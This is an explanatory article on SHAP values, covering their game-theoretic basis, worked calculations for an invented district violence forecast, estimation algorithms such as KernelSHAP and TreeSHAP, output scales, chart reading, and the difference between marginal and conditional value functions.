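# SHAP values in high-stakes prediction: what they reveal and when they mislead

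## What SHAP explains and why people ask for it

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions made by a model. It compares the model's output for one case with its average output and divides the difference among the inputs. Each input gets a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s as a fair way to share a group's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave the method its name and present form. People now use it to justify predictions about borrowers, patients, security threats and armed conflict.

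### Models that are hard to read

A predictive model is a program that uses facts about a case, called features, to estimate something not yet known. The estimate is called a prediction. Developers train the model rather than writing its rules by hand. They run a learning algorithm on many past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions come close to those outcomes.

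An invented model forecasts violence in a country's districts from three features: the number of people killed in the district over the past year, how far rainfall fell short of normal, and a survey score for trust in local government. One district has had many recent deaths, a drought and low trust, and the model puts its risk of violence next quarter at 60%. The model's average prediction over a sample of cases, called the background data, is 10%. This average is the base value. SHAP divides the gap of 50 percentage points among the three features by giving each an attribution, which is the number an explanation method assigns to a feature for one prediction. The three attributions must sum to 50 points.

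Whether anyone needs such an explanation depends on the kind of model. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so an official could find drought's part in the forecast by looking at one weight. A single decision tree is also readable, since a chain of yes-or-no questions (more than 20 deaths last year? rainfall below 70% of normal?) leads from the top of the tree to a prediction. But Lundberg and Lee observe that the most accurate models on large modern datasets are often complex. A tree ensemble, for example, combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. Drought may appear in most of them, and its effect in each depends on the answers to the questions above it, so no single number in the ensemble measures drought's effect.

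A neural network passes the features through successive layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear step between layers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe the inside of a modern model as potentially millions of interdependent variables, which they think are extremely hard to convey to a layperson. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can take in even a linear explanation if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it.

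### Explaining a model from outside

One response is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists decision trees and regression models among the most common. Researchers disagree about how much using such a model reduces accuracy, if at all.

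The other response is to keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the prediction that a separate method produces after training. SHAP is one such method. Many of these methods only need to run the model on chosen inputs and collect the outputs, without access to its internals. Lundberg and Lee begin their argument for SHAP by noting that a simple model is its own best explanation, whereas an ensemble or a deep network needs a second, simpler "explanation model" to approximate it. That second model can approximate the first badly, a risk people avoid when they read the original directly.

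Post-hoc explanations may cover one prediction (local) or the whole model (global). SHAP values are local. Lundberg and Lee explained why they started with single predictions in a precursor paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). A linear model has one set of coefficients that holds for every case, while a complex model has no such short summary, but its behaviour on one particular case is easier to describe. Analysts often average the sizes of SHAP values over many cases to rank the features of the model as a whole. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Lundberg, ranks features this way for a model of subscription renewals, with discounts, advertising spending and reported bugs at the top. Such a ranking does not show how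 much each feature matters in a single case, since drought could matter little across the country and still account for much of one district's 60%.

Several related methods also explain individual predictions. LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, runs the model on many altered copies of a case and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual one. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different output, without giving any feature a score.

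Two sound methods can disagree about the same prediction because an attribution depends partly on the rule chosen for dividing credit. Consider an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the whole rise to the first input, because that input determines the output, while Shapley's rule gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

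### From sharing a crop to sharing a prediction

Shapley's original problem was how to divide money among players who can earn more together than apart. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes his solution as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random, and illustrates it with a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own no land.

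With invented numbers, suppose the crop is worth 60 if one peasant works the landlord's field and 90 if two do. The landlord and the two peasants arrive in random order, and each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds. If the landlord arrives first, he adds nothing, because nobody is there to work the field. He adds 60 if he arrives second and 90 if he arrives last. The three positions are equally likely, so his Shapley value is the average of these amounts, 50. The peasants get 20 each, and the three shares add up to the full crop of 90.

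*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied this rule to single predictions. The features are the players, and a coalition is a subset of features treated as known while the rest are treated as unknown. The payoff is the difference between the prediction for a case and the expected prediction with no features known. This approach was meant to fix a fault in earlier methods, which hid one feature at a time and recorded how far the prediction moved. Those methods go wrong when features overlap. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and both are 1. Hiding either input alone leaves the output at 1, so both appear irrelevant even though the output depends on them.

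Considering every subset avoids this absurd result. When neither input is known, the expected output is ¾, because three of the four possible combinations give a 1. Knowing either input raises it to 1. Shapley's rule divides the ¼ increase equally, so each input gets ⅛.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to give users of any model the kind of explanation doctors already had with the naive Bayes classifier, a simple model whose predictions break up easily into contributions from each feature. They wanted this partly so users could switch to a better model without having to learn a new kind of explanation. Their opening example applies naive Bayes to the Titanic's passengers. The overall chance of survival was 32%, and the model gave one woman a 67% chance. Being female raised her chances, travelling third class lowered them, and being an adult lowered them slightly.

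In 2017, Lundberg and Lee mostly unified existing methods. They showed that six of them, including LIME, explain a prediction in the same form, as a base value plus one number per feature. They then proved that, among explanations of that form, only Shapley values have a certain set of desirable properties. They also offered faster ways to estimate the values. They had presented their 2016 precursor as an extension of Štrumbelj's method. The uniqueness result is easy to overinterpret because it holds only once a value function is chosen, and different value functions give different SHAP values for the same prediction. A value function is the rule that defines what the model predicts when only some of the features are known.

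### Four questions in one request

The demand for explanations has grown along with the use of the models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms reported that they already used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Phillips and colleagues attribute part of the demand to law, citing the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the EU's data protection regulation. Štrumbelj and Kononenko noted that medical practitioners were reluctant to rely on machine learning even where it often outperformed the alternatives, and hoped that explanations would make predictions easier to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Wachter and colleagues focus on the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest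 it, or learn how to get a better one next time.

An official who asks for an explanation of the 60% forecast may want to know what the model used to arrive at it, what would change the model's output, what causes violence in the district, or whether the forecast is right. SHAP directly addresses only the first question.

SHAP values describe the model's calculation. If a prediction is 50 points above average, they divide those 50 points among inputs such as recent deaths, drought and low trust. That is the right kind of answer to a question about what the model used, but we still need to test how well the values match what the model relies on.

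A SHAP value does not tell you how the output would change if an input changed. In the earlier model that returns 1 if either input is 1, each input has an attribution of ⅛, but setting one of them to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Setting both to 0 lowers it by 1, which is four times the sum of the attributions. Similarly, the drought attribution in the district is not the amount by which the forecast would drop if the rains came back. Running the model again with different rainfall would show that, as would a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough, a figure that a SHAP value for income does not provide.

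SHAP explains how a model makes its predictions, which can differ from what causes the outcome. Dillon and colleagues simulated their subscription data, so they knew the true effect of every feature. SHAP showed that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal slightly less likely. The pattern arises because customers who badly need the product use it more, hit more bugs, bother to report them, and renew anyway. SHAP displayed the model's pattern correctly, and the pattern is useful for projecting next year's revenue. But it would mislead someone deciding how to keep customers, because adding bugs would slightly reduce renewals. The forecast of violence could be misread in the same way. Low trust might raise the predicted risk because distrust leads people to fight, or because abusive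 policing produces both the distrust and the fighting, and the attribution could be identical in either case.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of a decision from the accuracy of an explanation, and an explanation can be faithful to the model even when the prediction is wrong. The attributions for the district sum to 50 points by construction, and they would still do so if the true risk were 5%. Evidence about the 60% forecast has to come from outcomes. If the forecasts are accurate, violence should follow in about six out of ten of the many districts with a forecast near 60%.

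Explanations can still help people catch a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it scored 94% on messages held back from training. LIME then showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, a quirk of the dataset that would not hold elsewhere. Readers could recognize the problem from LIME's list of words because they knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. An analyst who is shown that a forecast of violence relies on recent deaths, drought and low trust can't spot a problem this way, because all three look like sensible reasons to expect violence whether or not the forecast is any good.

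### High stakes and the four NIST principles

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does serious harm and is hard to reverse. Phillips and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, loan applications and jail sentences as areas where AI systems already contribute to decisions about people's lives. Some mistakes in these areas are easier to put right than others, since a bank can reconsider a refused loan but a court can't give back a year in prison. Phillips and colleagues also note that risk assessments commonly consider both the likelihood of a bad outcome and its impact. A model's error rate relates only to the likelihood. In the invented district, a false alarm could send soldiers into a quiet area and a missed warning could leave families where they will be attacked, and correcting the model later would not undo either mistake.

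The NIST report sets out four principles for systems that are intended or required to be explainable. These principles are a reasonable guide to the standards a SHAP chart must meet when an official is about to act on it.

NIST's *explanation* principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs. It sets no standard for their quality, so even a misleading SHAP chart satisfies it.

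A *meaningful* explanation must make sense to its intended recipients, so it depends on who they are. A developer looking for faults and a regulator checking compliance want different things from the same system, and a district governor who doesn't know what a base value is may take "+20 points for drought" to mean that drought causes a fifth of the violence.

*Explanation accuracy*, which researchers usually call fidelity, requires that the explanation correctly reflect how the system reached its output. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that it can conflict with meaningfulness, because a short explanation that everyone understands may leave out much of what the model does. For example, three numbers for one forecast are easy to read partly because they omit how drought and distrust interact.

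*Knowledge limits* requires that a system operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output. In the report's example, a bird species classifier given a picture of an apple should indicate that it found no bird. SHAP has no equivalent output. It will still divide the forecast for a district unlike any in the training data into three attributions, so somebody has to check separately whether the model should be making a forecast there at all.

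## Computing the values

SHAP divides the invented district's 50 points into 28 for recent deaths, 10 for drought and 12 for low trust. Checking those figures by hand requires eight predictions, one for each coalition of the three features, including the empty one.

| Features treated as known | Prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Recent deaths | 0.30 |
| Drought | 0.14 |
| Low trust | 0.16 |
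| Recent deaths and drought | 0.40 |
| Recent deaths and low trust | 0.42 |
| Drought and low trust | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.60 |

Most models cannot run with features missing, so every figure except the last is an average. To get the one for drought alone, an analyst takes each district in the background data, replaces its rainfall with this district's rainfall, runs the model and averages the outputs. (This is the marginal way of filling in unknown features, and conditional SHAP could produce a different table.)

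### The formula

For a model with $M$ features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of features, $S$ is any coalition without $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The value function $v$ gives the predictions in the table. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when $i$ joins $S$, and the sum runs over every coalition without $i$.

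The fraction is a weight equal to the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have joined before $i$ does, if the features join one at a time in random order. With three features there are six orders. Recent deaths come first in two of them, so the empty coalition gets a weight of 1/3. They come last in another two, so the coalition of drought and low trust also gets 1/3. In one of the remaining orders only drought comes before recent deaths, and in the other only low trust does, so each of these single-feature coalitions gets a weight of 1/6.

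| Already known | Before | After adding deaths | Change | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.0667 |
| Drought | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 1/6 | 0.0433 |
| Low trust | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 1/6 | 0.0433 |
| Drought and low trust | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 1/3 | 0.1267 |

The products add up to 0.28. For drought, the four changes are 0.04, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.18, and their sum with the same weights is 0.10. For low trust, the changes are 0.06, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.20, and their weighted sum is 0.12.

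### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties that they think an attribution should have.

*Local accuracy* means that the base value and the attributions add up to the prediction, as in 0.10 + 0.28 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.60. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) restates this property to give zero to any feature that never changes the prediction, whichever coalition it joins. *Consistency* means that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in a new model as in the old one, its attribution does not fall.

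Some popular methods lack consistency, even though it seems an obvious requirement. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of two small decision trees that score a patient who has both a fever and a cough. Tree A outputs 80 when both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. Tree B does the same but adds 10 whenever there is a cough, so cough matters more in B. The Saabas method, an older heuristic named after its inventor, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average output. It gives cough 40 points in tree A but only 25 in tree B, because B splits on cough first. SHAP gives cough 30 points in A and 35 in B.

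Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley formula satisfies all three properties, building on a 1985 result by Peyton Young. Their proof holds "for a given simplified input mapping", which in practice means that the table of eight predictions is already filled in.

Another value function might fill in the table differently by accounting for the tendency of districts with droughts to have more deaths. Knowing only about the drought might then give 0.20 instead of 0.14, and knowing about drought and low trust might give 0.28 instead of 0.22. The formula would then assign 25 points to deaths, 13 to drought and 12 to low trust. Both sets of values satisfy all three properties, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in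 Shapley-based attribution.

A theorem cannot show that these three properties are the ones a user cares about. Lundberg, Erion and Lee asked 34 people recruited online to divide the credit in tree A, and the most common answer was the equal split that SHAP gives. This is weak evidence that users care about these properties, since the tree treats the two symptoms identically and equal shares are the natural guess.

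### How interactions disappear

When no other feature is known, recent deaths add 20 points to the forecast, drought adds 4 and low trust adds 6. These effects total 30 points, but the forecast is 50 points above the base value. The other 20 points come from interactions, meaning effects that appear only when features occur together. Deaths and drought together add 6 points beyond what they add separately (40 − 30 − 14 + 10). Deaths and low trust add another 6, drought and low trust add 2, and the last 6 appear only when all three are known.

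Shapley's rule splits each interaction equally among the features that take part in it. Recent deaths get 20 points of their own, plus 3 from the interaction with drought, 3 from the interaction with low trust and 2 from the three-way interaction, for a total of 28. Likewise, drought gets 4 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 10 and low trust gets 6 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 12.

The three SHAP values are not enough to recover the interactions. A model in which deaths added 28 points, drought 10 and low trust 12, whatever else was known, would have the same SHAP values for this district. But with deaths unknown, that model would predict 32%, while the one in the table predicts 22%.

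In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values as a remedy. These consist of a main effect for each feature and a joint effect for each pair of features. In the district, the main effects are 19 points for deaths, 3 for drought and 5 for low trust. The joint effects are 9 points for deaths with drought, 9 for deaths with low trust and 5 for drought with low trust. The three-way effect is spread among all six figures. The drawback is that the output is long, since a model with 30 features has 30 main effects and 435 joint effects.

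### Why the cost doubles with each feature

A feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions. Three features form 8 coalitions, ten form 1,024, and thirty form more than a billion. A mortality model that Lundberg, Erion and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper has 79 features, which form about 6 × 10²³ coalitions. Each coalition requires one run of the model for every case in the background data.

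Algorithms can avoid going through the coalitions one by one, but only for some kinds of model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general. No algorithm can compute them for every model in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P = NP, which is an open question.

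Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that marginal SHAP takes polynomial time for linear regression, single decision trees and ensembles that add up their trees' scores. It is intractable for ensembles that decide by a majority vote of their trees. For neural networks, they proved that even the simplest form of SHAP, which replaces the background data with a single fixed reference case, is computationally hard. Conditional SHAP is NP-hard even for one decision tree when the probabilities come from an ordinary dataset.

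Exact SHAP values can be hard to compute even for readable models. People choose neural additive models and explainable boosting machines because they can inspect each feature's effect on a graph. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that computing exact SHAP values for these models is #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. All these results describe worst cases, though, and an analyst with 12 features can run through all 4,096 coalitions.

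### Sampling the orders

Permutation sampling is the most direct way to estimate the values. The algorithm draws a random order of the features, adds them one at a time, credits each with the change it produces in the model's prediction, and averages each feature's credits over many orders.

Suppose the algorithm first draws the order deaths, drought, low trust. The prediction rises from 0.10 to 0.30, then 0.40, then 0.60, so deaths gets 20 points of credit, drought 10 and low trust 20. These credits sum to 50, as they would for any order drawn, so a correct sum doesn't show whether the algorithm has drawn enough orders.

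Many implementations follow each order with its reverse. The reverse order here is low trust, drought, deaths, which get credits of 6, 6 and 38 points. Averaging the two orders gives 29 points for deaths, 8 for drought and 13 for low trust, which is close to the right answer after two draws. Each feature in a pair joins after the other in one of the two orders, so the average splits every two-way interaction equally, as the exact formula does. The remaining error comes entirely from the three-way effect.

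With many features the estimates settle slowly, and until they do, repeated runs give somewhat different attributions.

### KernelSHAP: fitting a line to the coalitions

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, reaches the Shapley values by regression. It looks for one number per feature such that the base value plus the numbers of the known features comes as close as possible to the prediction for each coalition. Closeness means the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. The empty coalition and the full one must fit exactly, and a coalition of $s$ features gets the weight

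$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

where $\binom{M}{s}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. With three features, the weight is 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3 for a single feature and 2/(3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3 for a pair, so all six partial coalitions count equally. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

The regression for the district is small enough to do by hand. For recent deaths, the coalition with only deaths gives an initial estimate of 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the coalition with everything except deaths gives 0.60 − 0.22 = 0.38. Their average is 0.29. The same steps give 0.11 for drought and 0.13 for low trust. The three averages add up to 0.53, which is 0.03 too much, so the least-squares solution subtracts 0.01 from each. The result is 0.28, 0.10 and 0.12, as before.

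However, the line fits the coalitions badly. It gives 0.38 for deaths alone, where the model gives 0.30, and it overshoots all six partial coalitions by 6 to 10 points. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a much worse fit on a dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where the regression typically accounted for about 3% of the weighted variation in the model's probabilities. In such a case, the attributions can still be correct Shapley values, but they leave out nearly everything the model does when it has only some of the features.

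When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, KernelSHAP samples them. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on paired sampling, notes that the estimates converge on the true values as the sample grows. The sample size needed depends on the model. The standard improvement is to pair each sampled coalition with its complement, which contains all the features it leaves out. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for R and Python, presents this as a simple way to reduce the variance considerably.

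Researchers used this trick for years without a general account of why it worked so well, until Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) supplied one in *PolySHAP*. Their method fits a polynomial with extra terms for interactions, where KernelSHAP fits a line, and then divides each term equally among its features. They proved that ordinary KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a polynomial with a term for every pair of features. It therefore handles two-way interactions without fitting any terms for them, just as the reversed order did in the district.

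Adding higher-order terms improved the estimates further in their experiments, but each term is another unknown to fit and requires more runs of the model. Fumagalli and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark in which the four most accurate methods were permutation sampling, KernelSHAP, a version of KernelSHAP with better-chosen samples, and a method that fits a tree ensemble to the coalitions and corrects for the ensemble's errors.

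### TreeSHAP: using the structure of the trees

Explaining a whole dataset by sampling takes a lot of computation. Lundberg and colleagues calculated in 2019 that precise estimates for their kidney disease data, with 333 features and 10,745 hospital visits, would take almost two days of processor time, and that interaction values would take more than three years.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee published in 2018, computes exact values for tree ensembles instead. At a question about a known feature, it follows the branch that the case would take. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that went that way. In the fever and cough example, if fever is known, cough is unknown, and half of the training cases had a cough, Tree A gives the average of 80 and 0, which is 40.

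Repeating this for every coalition would still mean $2^M$ passes through each tree. TreeSHAP instead processes all the coalitions together. It tracks the proportion that would reach each branch, separately for each coalition size because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on size. At each leaf, it uses these proportions to calculate that leaf's contribution to each feature's value. The values for an ensemble are the sums of the values for its trees.

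For $T$ trees of at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, and $M$ features, the running time falls from order $TL2^M$ to order $TLD^2$, so it no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, took 0.08 seconds to explain.

The path-dependent variant of TreeSHAP averages by training shares. A second variant, background SHAP, fills in unknown features from the background data, as in the district's table, and takes time proportional to the number of background cases. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes a preprocessing step that makes background SHAP much faster, because the time then depends on the sum of the number of cases to explain and the number of background cases, rather than their product.

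The variants can give different values for the same prediction, and it is easy to use one without choosing it. Since version 0.47, the SHAP software package defaults to background SHAP if the user supplies background data and to path-dependent SHAP otherwise, according to its documentation. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (*Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, 2026) say that the path-dependent variant is the most widely used because it is fast, but that it can give different values for the same prediction when two trees compute the same function.

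Exact algorithms can also suffer from rounding errors. Wettenstein and colleagues found that the standard TreeSHAP became unstable when trees were more than 32 questions deep, because it subtracts large, nearly equal numbers and loses digits each time. Their replacement computes the same values differently. It treats each of the other features as known with probability $p$ and calculates how much the feature of interest then adds on average. For recent deaths in the district, the result is $0.20 + 0.12p + 0.06p^2$. Averaging that over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.28.

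A curve this smooth needs to be evaluated at only a few points, and eight were enough in practice even for very deep trees. On an ordinary processor, the new algorithm ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP across 12 test models. Explaining a 10,000-tree model's predictions for 1,000 cases took 5.6 seconds instead of 51.8. The developers of XGBoost, a popular library for training tree ensembles, have merged the code. The SHAP package uses XGBoost's code to compute path-dependent values, so many users will get the new algorithm without changing anything.

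*QuadraSHAP* (2026) tests tree explainers by adding the attributions to the base value and comparing the total with the prediction. It counts an explainer as broken if the largest gap exceeds 0.0001. This check is easy to reproduce and catches rounding errors, but attributions that pass may still be wrong, because crediting part of the prediction to the wrong feature leaves the total unchanged.

### Neural networks and other models

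DeepSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, is a fast approximation for neural networks. It treats the network as a chain of simple components, computes SHAP values for each component, and passes them back from the output to the inputs with a version of the chain rule from calculus. It assumes that the features are independent and treats the steps between components as linear. These simplifications make it fast but introduce an error that more computing time will not remove, unlike KernelSHAP's sampling error, which shrinks with more runs.

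For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is exactly its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for several other model families, including Gaussian processes and some neural networks that work on graphs. All these methods depend on the model's structure, so an outside auditor who can only submit cases and read the outputs cannot use them.

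### Log-odds and percentages

The district's attributions are in percentage points because the table holds probabilities, but much software reports them in other units. For an XGBoost model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the SHAP package by default computes attributions for the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 10% chance has log-odds of about −2.2.

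A contribution in log-odds doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 5% to about 12.5%, a gain of 7.5 points, but it raises 50% to about 73%, a gain of 23. Someone who reads "+1.0" on a chart can't tell how much the probability changes without knowing the starting probability.

When the table's probabilities are converted to log-odds, the district's SHAP values are 1.46 for deaths, 0.51 for drought and 0.63 for low trust. Adding 1.46 to the base value raises the forecast from 10% to 32%, while subtracting it from the final forecast lowers it from 60% to 26%. These are changes of 22 and 34 percentage points rather than 28. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues point out that no simple exact adjustment turns one set of values into the other, so an analyst who wants percentage points has to compute the values again on that scale. According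 to the SHAP package's documentation, this is possible for tree models only with the variant that uses background data.

The choice of scale also affects how much the features seem to interact. In percentage points, deaths add 20 when nothing else is known and 38 when everything else is, almost twice as much. In log-odds, they add 1.35 and 1.67. Much of the apparent interaction arises because the same change in log-odds moves a probability further when it starts nearer to 50%.

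Near 0% or 100%, the probability scale makes strong evidence look weak. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, removing one of two overlapping clues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%. Both clues then get small attributions in percentage points, although the model relies on them heavily. A developer looking for faults may therefore want log-odds, while an official who has to act on a 60% forecast will probably understand percentage points better.

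*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) observes that a threshold on one scale always has an equivalent on the other. A bank could therefore refuse the same applicants but give them different explanations depending on which scale it used.

### Reading the charts

A waterfall chart shows one prediction. It starts at the base value and adds one bar per feature, pointing right for a positive attribution and left for a negative one, until it reaches the prediction. Charts usually sort the bars by size, with the smallest next to the base value. The bars for the district are as follows.

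| Bar | Runs from | To | Model's prediction with the features so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Low trust | 20% | 32% | 22% |
| Recent deaths | 32% | 60% | 60% |

Only the two ends of the chart are predictions. The model's figure for the coalition of drought and low trust is 22%, but the second bar stops at 32%. The two differ because the bars are averages over all the orders, and the chart lines them up in one order for convenience.

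A summary chart plots many cases, with a row for each feature and a dot in each row for each case. The dot's position shows the feature's SHAP value for that case, and its colour usually shows the feature's own value, with red for high and blue for low. If the red dots in the row for recent deaths lie to the right, high death tolls raise the forecast. Dots pile up where many cases have similar attributions. The order of the rows may depend on the output scale. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows the ranking of features changing between log-odds and probability for the same model.

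Comparing many explanations can reveal interactions that a single explanation doesn't show. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues plotted blood pressure against its SHAP value for each person in the mortality data. The SHAP values differed widely among the many people with a reading of 180, because high blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk more for younger people.

The simplest chart ranks features by the average size of their SHAP values, with one bar per feature. It hides direction, so a feature that raises half the forecasts by 5 points and lowers the other half by 5 gets the same bar as one that raises them all by 5. It also doesn't separate how strong an effect is from how common it is. If drought adds 50 points in two districts out of a hundred and nothing in the rest, its average is 1 point, the same as a feature that shifts every forecast by 1 point. In the mortality data, many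 medical tests ranked low on average but had long tails of dots to the right, where each dot was a person whose abnormal result sharply raised their predicted risk of death.

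## Choosing how to fill in the unknown features

A model cannot run with features missing, so every SHAP value depends on what replaces them. In the district's table of eight predictions, the replacement values came from other districts in the background data. The two main ways to choose these values can lead to different conclusions about whether a feature matters at all.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

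Let $f$ be the model, $x_S$ the case's own values for the features in coalition $S$, and $X$ a case drawn at random from the background data. Marginal SHAP uses the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside the coalition. Their values come from random background cases, whatever the known features are, so a district in severe drought may borrow its death toll from one that has just flooded. Conditional SHAP uses

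$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

which averages the model's output only over cases that share the known values. The drought-stricken district then borrows death tolls from other districts in drought. If the features are independent of one another, the two formulas give the same answer.

Many papers call marginal SHAP "interventional", a term from causal inference, where an intervention sets a variable directly and so breaks its usual links with other variables. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, are careful to say that the intervention here is on the model's inputs. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers someone feeds into the algorithm, and only the numbers change. Typing in a different rainfall figure may change the forecast, but it reveals nothing about what rain would do to the violence.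 (Causal versions of Shapley values also exist, and they require a separate account of what causes what.)

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Suppose a much simpler model uses only whether a district had violence last year. It outputs 1 if so and 0 if not, and half of all districts had violence. Drought, also recorded as 1 or 0, has the same value as violence in 90% of districts. For a district with both, the prediction is 1 and the base value is 0.50, which leaves 0.50 to divide between the two features.

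| Features treated as known | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Violence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drought | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the marginal column, violence adds 0.50 whether it joins first or second, and drought adds nothing, so their SHAP values are 0.50 and 0. In the conditional column, drought adds 0.40 if it joins first, because 90% of districts with drought also had violence, and nothing if it joins second, for an average of 0.20. Violence adds 0.50 if it joins first and 0.10 if it joins second, for an average of 0.30. Drought therefore gets two-fifths of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

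This does not break the rule that a feature gets zero if it never changes a coalition's prediction. As Janzing and colleagues explain, such rules apply to the table of coalition values, and drought changes the values in the conditional column. The rules do not guarantee anything about the features the model uses.

The effect is easy to produce with real data. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The training method gave seven of the ten features a weight of zero, but conditional SHAP still gave those seven non-zero attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone reviewing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature its developers had successfully excluded.

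### Inputs that never occur

Marginal SHAP avoids this fault, but it gives rare combinations of features too much weight. To get the figure for drought alone, it pairs drought with "no violence" in half of the model's runs, although only 10% of districts with drought have no violence. With stronger correlations, some of the combinations may never occur. This does no harm when the model ignores drought, but a complex model may return almost anything for inputs unlike its training data, and marginal SHAP includes those outputs in its averages.

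Suppose that violence and drought always have the same value, and compare a model that uses only violence with one that uses only drought. Their forecasts are identical for every real district. Marginal SHAP gives all the credit to violence in the first model and to drought in the second. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25 in both models, because it never runs the models on a combination of values where their forecasts would differ.

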